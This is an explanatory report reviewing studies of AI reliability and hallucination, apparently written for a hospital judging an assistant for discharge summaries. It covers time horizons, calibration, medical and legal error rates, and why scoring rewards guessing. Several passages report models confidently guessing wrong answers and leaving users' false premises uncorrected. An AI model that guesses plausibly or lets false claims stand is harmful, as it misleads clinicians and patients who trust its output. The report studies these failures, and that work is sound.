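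Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, although the agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones. Even with this improvement, confidence was not useful on τ-bench for most models, because setting aside the least confident answers worked no better than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

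A weak agent can score as consistent by failing every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks. It might also partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes less consistent, even though most users would prefer the improved version.

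The study has other limits, most of them noted in the paper. It used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and a single agent program for each. A language model judged the safety violations. Setting the temperature to zero may have made some models look more consistent than they are in normal use. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, ran at their suppliers' default settings instead. None of the tasks was medical, so the hospital can use the study's test method, but the results don't show how reliable its own assistant is.

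A more basic objection is that sufficiently capable models would make separate reliability measures redundant, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can correctly report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks, and that two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways.

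The objection is partly right about consistency, since the minimum score is already 0.98 at 99.5% accuracy. It is much weaker for robustness, because high accuracy on one set of records does not guarantee high accuracy on records written in another style. It is wrong about confidence, because a confidence signal is more useful when errors are rare. If ten drafts in 2,000 contain a severe error, a signal that picked out those ten would help reviewers more than the same signal in a system with hundreds of errors, because reviewers would soon notice errors that frequent anyway.

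### How a higher success rate shortens the usable task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the results, and its usual form is

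$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%.

The choice of success rate can change which model looks better. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. METR's 80% horizon for the same model, published in December 2025, was 27 minutes, about a tenth as long. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the previous month, had a much shorter 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes but a slightly longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes.

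Extrapolating the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an estimated horizon of about two minutes at 95% success and about seven seconds at 99%. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR does not report a 99% horizon because this would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, but from a lower starting point.

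METR cautions that its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messier work. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so someone familiar with it would be faster. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean even odds on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

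The exact figures have also changed. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and re-estimated 14 models, most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and in May it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Such a figure means little without the success rate at which it was measured. Models did much worse on the update's tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI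 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons measured in tests exaggerate what models can do in real work. He reports that the length of task AI completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The evidence comes from one company, whose staff may have given the AI harder work as it improved. But it is a good reason not to conclude that an assistant can write discharge summaries reliably just because a doctor can write one in half an hour.

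### Confident errors that stay the same

Many systems release high-confidence answers and send the rest to a person. This works only if wrong answers have lower confidence than correct ones. Testers sometimes change the input slightly to try to expose the remaining high-confidence errors, on the theory that a confident wrong answer is more likely to change than a correct one.

Okutomi (2026) tested that theory in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*. He first asked GPT-4.1-mini 532 yes-or-no factual questions under three sets of instructions and counted the wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

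| Instructions | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers | Confidently wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 63.9% | 21.1% |
| Decline if the question is unclear | 42.7% | 74.4% | 2.8% |
| Check your own answer first; may decline | 57.1% | 67.4% | 6.4% |

Instructing the model that it could decline, rather than training it to, removed most of the confident errors but left more than 40% of the questions unanswered. About 7% of the remaining answers were still confidently wrong with the cautious instructions, and 11% with the self-check. The benefit also varied by subject. The self-check reduced a combined penalty for errors and unanswered questions in medical epidemiology but increased it in literature and technical standards.

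Okutomi then took 40 questions that GPT-4.1-mini had answered confidently and correctly and 40 that it had answered confidently but wrongly. He ran the questions through three smaller open models, added slight random noise to the numbers that represent the text, and measured how far the models' internal states moved. The two groups showed no clear difference. Rewording a smaller set of questions for two of the models gave a similar result, which suggests that a confident error can be as stable as a correct answer.

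This is suggestive evidence from a small study by one author, who wrote the questions with the help of a language model. GPT-4.1-mini made the errors, but the internal measurements came from other models, which might have answered the same questions correctly. For at least two of the three models, the margin of error allows a difference of about half a standard deviation. The test also measured movement inside the models, not whether their final answers changed. The study therefore gives the hospital no reason to assume that rewording exposes confident errors, though it does not prove that rewording fails to do so.

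Across the 11 subjects, the measured error rate indicated where the self-check would help, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Neither the model's uncertainty nor how much its confidence varied between instructions did. Eleven subjects are few, but Okutomi sensibly recommends using expert-labelled samples to find the areas with many confident errors and sending those areas to human review.

Routing by confidence would be risky for the hospital, even with the useful signal in the invented example. Suppose it stopped reviewing the 1,800 drafts with 99% confidence, and the ten severe errors a month were spread across confidence levels in the same way as the other flaws. On average, 1.8 of them would go out unreviewed, and reviewers who catch 80% would miss about 1.6 of the other 8.2. The hospital would then release about 3.4 severe errors a month, above its limit of two. With ten severe errors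 a month, it could meet the limit only if none were in the confident drafts.

It is therefore safer to add a second reviewer when confidence is low than to remove the first when confidence is high. If the hospital wanted to release confident drafts unreviewed, those drafts would have to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 on their own. To show that they do, the hospital would need 3,000 confident drafts without a severe error, which would take about seven weeks to collect.

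## What published measurements show in medicine, law and research

The hospital's own tests would take months, so it makes sense to start with published measurements. Reported failure rates for language models range from about 1% to over 60%. Differences between models explain only part of that range, because researchers also differ in how hard their questions are, what they count as a failure and what total they divide the failures by.

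*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is one of the harder tests. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal problems, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three answers. The model being tested was instructed to cite sources for its factual claims. In the first three subjects, an automated grader took five claims from each answer and looked up the cited sources, in full text where possible. A claim failed if its source did not exist or did not support it. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the grader judged each answer as a whole and failed it if its code installed, imported or called something that does not exist.

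| Failure rate (%) | Average | Medicine | Research | Law | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 44.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38.2 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 35.6 | 15.8 |

The best average, 30.2%, combines a share of claims in three subjects with a share of answers in the fourth. To save money, the team scored only 100 of the 250 questions in each of the first three subjects, which still gave up to 1,500 claims per subject. Web search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5, mostly through reductions in research and medicine. With web search, the rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and Claude Opus 4.5 in programming, but these increases could be due to chance.

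A statement fails this test if the model cites no source that supports it, even if the statement is true. Without search, the models had to cite papers and guidelines from memory, and half of the research questions concerned papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The failure rates of 74% to 86% therefore mainly show that models should not be relied on for references they cannot look up.

### Invented references and real ones that do not fit

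A citation can fail either because the work does not exist as described or because it does not contain what the model attributes to it. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions, for the claim that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

Search nearly eliminated the first kind of failure on the research questions but left much of the second.

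| Research questions | Reference wrong or non-existent | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Checking whether a reference exists is easy to automate, but it would catch few of these errors. To catch the rest, someone has to read the source. With search, 52.6% of GPT-5.2's claims failed and only 6.4% had a bad reference, so about 88% of its failing claims cited a real work. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was about 76%.

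Fan and colleagues suggest that a paper's title appears on many web pages, while its details often appear only in the full text. The models also could not open PDF files from their search results. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which probably explains part of the gap in their scores. A system that cites an encyclopedia page it can read will score better than one that cites a specialist paper after reading only the summary, although a researcher might prefer the paper.

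The grader is a further source of error. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The grader agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the content, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content. If the same 12% disagreement on content applied throughout, a measured failure rate of 30% could mean a true rate anywhere from 18%, if every disagreement were a false alarm, to 42%, if every one were a missed failure. The true rate is probably nearer the middle of that range, but the ranking of systems is more trustworthy than the rates.

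Within a conversation, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer also reappeared in later answers, and failure rates rose from turn to turn in tasks that required citations. An assistant that writes each discharge summary in a single pass avoids this build-up of errors, unless doctors ask it to revise the draft several times.

### Severe errors in medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured the potential for harm directly, rather than counting errors such as wrong citations, which may harm no one. The team has since extended the study to models from mid-2026. The cases came from 100 real messages in which doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice, reworked so that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated about 40 possible actions, such as ordering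 a test or starting a drug. They judged the harm of taking an inappropriate action and of leaving out an appropriate one. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

One study tested 20 recent language models and four widely used clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions, which a test of factual precision alone would miss.

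The best rate is nearly six times the hospital's limit of 1 draft in 200, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The models had to work out what a patient needed, whereas a discharge summary reports decisions that doctors have already made. The automated grader also often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might have added unprompted. On the other hand, requiring all three physicians to agree kept the severe count down.

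The benchmark has 1,100 items, but 1,000 of them are variants of the original 100, with changed details that should not affect the advice. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on versions of the same case. The design-effect formula therefore implies that 1,100 items in groups of 11 provide about as much information as 115 to 185 independent cases. That is enough to distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 25%, but not to establish that any system's rate is below 1%. Every model did worse on the variants than on the originals, though the clinical search tools declined less.

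Those four tools had the lowest rates of severe error, with no significant differences between them. Asking for a complete answer improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because the clinical tools' makers had already tuned the instructions. A hospital that adds its own instruction to "be thorough" to a finished product should therefore check whether it helps.

Earlier results on patients' questions fall in the same range. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models of the GPT-4o generation gave unsafe responses to 5–13% of 222 questions.

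The information a model receives with a question can matter more than the choice of model. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 text-only multiple-choice questions on radiology and varied the accompanying information. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to real harm, delay or serious mismanagement, and the team defined a high-risk error as choosing one of these. The last column of the table is derived from the two before it.

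| Information supplied | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Explanation by clinicians who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
| The same, plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Result of a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| Report from a search in several steps | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |

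In a sixth condition, the team filled each model's input with as much retrieved text as it could hold. Accuracy was 74.0%, roughly the same as with no extra text, and answers took about 50% longer.

The paper's title overstates the result. Across these five conditions, between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk, so high-risk errors mostly fell when total errors fell. The exception was between the two search conditions, where the longer search raised accuracy by 2.1 points but also raised high-risk errors by 0.7 points. This justifies measuring high-risk errors separately, but it isn't enough to expect that safety will generally worsen as accuracy improves.

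Wind and colleagues also calculate that the condition explains 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model's family only 8%. Two of the six conditions inflate the 45% figure because they supplied text written to support the right answer, which no real search can do. The hospital's case lies somewhere between the conditions, because a patient's record usually contains the right dose, but among old notes and contradictions that nobody has removed.

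They also found that, without evidence, more than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of 15 of the 200 questions. These 15 questions account for at least a third of all high-risk errors made without evidence. The hospital could guard more easily against errors concentrated in a few questions, provided someone had identified those questions. Confidence, measured by how consistently a model repeated its answer, was a poor guide to high-risk errors, averaging 87.8% for them and 94.9% for correct answers.

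Combining models gave mixed results. In the radiology study, majority votes among three models were no better than the best of the three alone, and on 5.9% of questions all three chose the same wrong option without evidence. Wu and colleagues had models review medical advice and found that a reviewer from a different company improved the score by 2.6 points more than a model reviewing its own work. The quality of the last reviewer mattered more than the mix of models. This fits the earlier warning about using a second copy of the assistant as a safeguard, because a different model shares some of the assistant's faults, but fewer than a copy does.

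### Law, and questions that contain a falsehood

Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues of commercial legal research tools. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting and without search, had the lowest failure rate on these questions, at 25.7% of claims. It failed on 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting and 33.5% at the medium one. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned longer also wrote longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to make errors. Buyers therefore cannot assume that paying for more reasoning will reduce errors.

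A false statement can also come from the user. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 questions on health and 100 each on finance and law that begin with a false claim. In one, the user claims that the first successful organ transplant was a heart, then asks who performed the first heart transplant. A model that only names the surgeon answers the question correctly but fails the test, because the user is left with the false belief. Of six models, only GPT-5 corrected this claim. The hospital would face the same problem if a doctor asked for "a summary for this patient, who has no allergies" and the record listed an allergy.

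GPT-5 corrected 90.2% of the false statements overall and more than 90% in law. The five freely downloadable models averaged between 69% and 78%. In law, four of those five did worse on basic questions than on advanced ones, and the average across all six models was 70% on basic questions and 76% on advanced ones. Szelestey and colleagues suggest that the cause may be popular legal myths in the training text, such as the belief that police may demand identification from anyone without a reason.

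The ranking depends on how unusable answers are scored. Qwen3-Next-80B, one of the open models, scored 73.3% when blank and garbled responses counted as failures. The team then removed the questions that had produced such responses from every model's score, and Qwen3-Next-80B rose to 94.7%, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.4%. Many of the unusable answers concerned police powers, pregnancy or mental health, where safety filters may have cut the model off, so the second score leaves out some of the most sensitive questions. The hospital should count blank drafts separately from wrong ones, because a blank draft reduces coverage while a wrong one is a hazard.

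GPT-5's score calls for some caution because GPT-5 helped write the questions and a smaller model from the same family graded the answers. Human reviewers agreed with 90% to 95% of the grades in a sample. Neither this study nor *HalluHard* tested lawyers on the same questions, so their results do not show whether the models are better or worse than a lawyer.

### General tests and the newest models

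Most of the models above are at least a generation old. The most recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a general test of knowledge that has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. A model loses points for wrong answers but not for refusals. When the test appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question falsely than correctly.

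Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, drops questions that had become too easy. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Scores on the published and the secret questions are almost identical across 86 models, which suggests that developers have not gained much by training on the published ones.

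The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers:

$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{declined}}$$

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, this model answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is much higher, about 69%, because it is calculated only over the 32% of responses that are not correct (22 divided by 32). That rate is about three times the chance that an answer is false. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses less often. Its hallucination rate is 11%, and by the same calculation it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and fewer than 5% wrongly.

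Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A model could also reach 4% by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

FACTS, a set of tests from Google, shows how much an average can depend on which tests it includes. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model when FACTS launched, with an overall accuracy of 68.8%. This was the average of 83.8% with web search, 76.4% from memory, 69.0% when answering from a supplied document and 46.1% on images. Without the images, the average would have been 76.4%. The hospital's assistant reads text and answers from a document, so the 69.0% is the relevant score. GPT-5 did slightly better on that test, with 69.6%, although it scored 20 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro when answering from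 memory. Both models have newer successors.

Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its August 2025 document on GPT-5, reported that GPT-5 models made false claims at a rate of about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics. This self-reported rate leaves little room for improvement, which was one of Fan and colleagues' reasons for building a harder test.

### Why published rates run from 1% to over 60%

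| Source and system | Questions | Failure counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on LongFact, cited by Fan and colleagues; GPT-5 family, no search | Well-documented topics | False claim | Claims | About 1% |
| Wu and colleagues; best and worst systems | Doctors' questions to specialists | Potential for severe harm | Cases | 2.9% and 24.6% |
| Wind and colleagues; 34 models, no evidence | Radiology, multiple choice | Answer that directly supports unsafe care | Questions | 1.8% |
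| The same answers | | High-risk error | Questions | 12.0% |
| The same answers | | Any wrong answer | Questions | 26.5% |
| Artificial Analysis; Claude Fable 5.1 (calculated) | Difficult facts in 42 topics | Wrong answer | All questions | About 22% |
| The same answers | | Wrong answer | Responses that were not correct | About 69% |
| Fan and colleagues; Claude Opus 4.5 with search | Detailed questions in four subjects | Missing or unsupported source; faulty code | Claims; answers for code | 30.2% |
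| The same model without search | The same | The same | The same | 60.0% |

The radiology rows come from the same set of answers, and the rate falls from 26.5% to 1.8% only because the definition of failure becomes narrower. Both rates are correct, so a supplier could truthfully advertise 1.8% while a critic quotes 26.5%.

Difficulty explains another large part of the spread. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of the questions correctly, which is close to the highest score possible because about 3% of the test's own answers are wrong. Models from the same family failed on roughly half of their claims about research papers. Obscure facts are especially risky. When Fan and colleagues asked about little-known but real artworks and papers, models tended to guess, whereas they more often declined to answer when the work was invented. A test built from invented items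 would therefore make the models look more cautious than they are.

The error rate is higher when counted by document than by claim. If 1% of the claims in the hospital's drafts were false, as in OpenAI's figure, and the errors were independent, about 26% of the drafts, or 520 of the 2,000 a month, would contain at least one false claim.

The choice of denominator can even reverse the ranking of models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models name software packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under such a name. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five per package mention (5.02%) but the lowest per answer (2.15%). Its rate per answer was low partly because it refused 31.5% of the requests, and a refusal counts as an answer but contains no invented package. Without the refusals, that rate would be about 3.1%. The study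 also offers a rare comparison over time using the same measure. The lowest rate per mention was 3.59% in 2024 and 3.63% in 2026.

Factuality and faithfulness can differ just as widely. *HalluScore* (2026) measures both, using Arabic questions chosen because they tend to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 had the lowest hallucination rates of the models tested, at 25.15% for factuality and 0.73% for faithfulness. The same results could therefore be cited to claim that GPT-5 hallucinates less than 1% of the time or about a quarter of the time.

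The hospital should look first for tests that give the model a document and require it to use only what the document says. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes two such rankings from Vectara, a company that has tracked models' faithfulness in summaries since 2023. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of reasoning over long and fragmented medical records, written for people who review insurance claims. In its legal test, work that meets every grading criterion still receives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, a rule worth copying. None of these tests counts allergies missing from discharge summaries, but a system that does badly on them is a poor candidate for a longer trial.

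### How models compare with experts

Models now outscore many qualified doctors on written medical advice. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians in the United States write plans for the same 100 cases and graded them by the same rubric. Many of the AI systems working alone outscored the physicians. Physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 did better but still scored below those systems.

The physicians were generalists answering questions that other generalists had referred to specialists, and specialists set the standard, so the result doesn't show that the models outperform doctors in general. The scoring rewards completeness, which favours a program that can list 20 follow-up actions in seconds over a doctor who writes down the five that matter. Eight language models also proposed the rubric's actions before physicians reviewed and rated them, so a sound idea that occurred only to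 a doctor may have earned no credit. Still, the rubric gave extra weight to severe errors, and omitting a test that three specialists consider vital is a substantive error. The evidence favours the models for writing a thorough first plan in an outpatient case.

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's programming model Codex 5.2 with statisticians who had entered a contest in 2016. Each entrant had to write one program that would estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets, without seeing the data. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. To test the model's consistency, Perrett and colleagues gave it the contestants' instructions 20 times and ran every program it wrote.

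| Result | Programs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Similar in accuracy to mid-ranking human entries | 8 |
| Ran, but clearly less accurate than the human entries | 4 |
| Ran, with catastrophic errors | 5 |
| Did not run | 3 |

None of the 20 programs matched the best human entries. The eight good programs all used a well-tested software package for the difficult part. In most of the others, the model wrote a statistical method from scratch and made conceptual mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the observations with the largest errors. Even the good programs understated their uncertainty more than most of the statisticians' entries did.

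The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The statisticians chose to enter, could test their programs on their own data and submitted only a finished version, while the study kept each of the model's first attempts. The study also covers only one task and one model, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Perrett and colleagues reply that coaching the model to a better result would take the expertise it is supposed to replace. That is a fair answer to the claim that the model can work alone, but a weaker one if a statistician supervises the model, since the supervisor could insist on the tested package.

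The size of an error also affects whether a supervisor would catch it. The three programs that failed to run could not mislead anyone. Two others were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations (a measure of how widely the outcomes normally vary), which any statistician would notice. Another catastrophic program was wrong by about 3 standard deviations. That is nearly four times what researchers conventionally call a large effect, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a remarkable discovery.

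## Getting models to stop guessing

Many of the errors in the published tests were guesses, such as the answers Fan and colleagues got about obscure papers. The hospital would much rather see "dose not found in the record" than a plausible wrong dose, so it needs to know why models guess and how far anyone can stop them from guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace guessing to two causes. Learning to predict text makes some false statements unavoidable at first, and the tests developers use afterwards reward answering even when the model is unsure. Three of the four authors work or used to work at OpenAI.

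### Why learning from text produces false statements

Developers begin by training a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, a stage known as *pretraining*. It would be natural to expect error-free text to produce an error-free model. Kalai and colleagues prove otherwise by comparing two tasks, writing a valid text and recognising one:

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. Assume that the training text contains no errors.
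2. Set a recognition test. Half of its texts come from the same distribution as the training text and count as valid. The other half are errors picked at random.
3. Let the language model take the test. If it would write a text with a probability above $1/|E|$, label the text valid, and otherwise label it an error.
4. Compare the mistakes in the test with the errors in the model's own writing. Each error above the threshold makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, which is at least twice as much. Valid texts below the threshold also lead to false output. If the model gives the right total probability to everything below the threshold, the few valid texts there can take up only a small part of it, and the rest goes to errors.

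The result is a lower limit on the share of the model's output that is wrong:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of the recognition test the model gets wrong. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration: the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their actual share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. If a model gets 10% of the test wrong, errors outnumber valid texts by 100 to 1, and $\delta$ is 0.01, then at least 18% of what the model writes is false.

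The limit matters only where valid texts are hard to recognise. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so pretrained models rarely misspell words. Other errors occur because the model is too simple. An older model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", and if both are equally common it will be wrong at least half the time. Birthdays are hard because no pattern connects a person to a date.

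### Facts that appear once in the training text

Suppose a training text mentions birthdays many millions of times, and 20% of these mentions are the only mention of that person's birthday. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen exactly once in a large sample is close to the chance that the next item will be new. About one in five later birthday questions will therefore concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that the true date could just as well be drawn after training, since nothing the model learned depends on it. The model can then do no better than chance at recognising the right date, so it gets half of this part of the test wrong, or about 10% of the whole test. Doubling that 10% gives an error rate of about 20% over all birthday questions.

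The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many other facts are missing from it. The facts that appear once are not themselves the errors, because the model may have memorised them.

The exact limit, which holds with at least 99% probability, is slightly lower than 20%. If $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, $N$ is the number of examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, then

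$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{\min |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so with $s$ at 20% and no miscalibration, the lower limit on the error rate is 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses the rest. Its error rate would be just under 20%, apart from a similar sampling margin, so no proof could raise the lower limit much.

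In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations. False output rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, worsened the models' calibration and in some cases halved their false output, as the theory would suggest.

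The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training examples, and that each fact is independent of the others and has one correct answer written in one way. Relaxing some of these assumptions would probably raise the error rate. The theorem also assumes good calibration, but later training can deliberately break that assumption. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, which is consistent with the theorem because $\delta$ is then large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain.

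So the 20% applies to a model straight after pretraining. It does not predict how many errors remain after further training, or in a system that can search for the answer. It also does not limit how accurately the hospital's assistant can copy a dose from the record. It is more relevant when the record lacks the dose and the assistant supplies one from what it learned in training.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

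After pretraining, developers train the model further and compare versions on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Its grading scale may still rate "I don't know" below an answer graded fair despite factual errors.

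Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA. The last column subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although more than three quarters of its responses are wrong. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained rather than because it had less knowledge.

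A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p - (1-p)L$ from answering, which is positive only if

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty $L$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score from guessing at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
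| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, a guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average, while abstaining scores 0.

Even a threshold of 90% is far too low for doses, because it allows answers with almost a one in ten chance of being wrong. Holding each claim to the hospital's limit of one severe error in 6,000 would require a penalty of 5,999. The average claim would be safer than the threshold requires, so a lower threshold might be enough, but the hospital would still have to test the resulting drafts.

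### Stating the penalty in the question

Many school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question itself, an approach they call an *open rubric*. A model could then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large. They want existing tests to adopt open rubrics, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

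One experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a safeguard, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The safeguard had each model answer twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores for penalties of 0 and 1 are enough to work out, to within a point or two, the results when the questions did not mention scoring.

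| Without → with the safeguard | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The safeguard removed about two to four wrong answers for every right answer it lost. But all four models would have dropped on an accuracy leaderboard, so a developer who cared about the ranking would have left the safeguard out.

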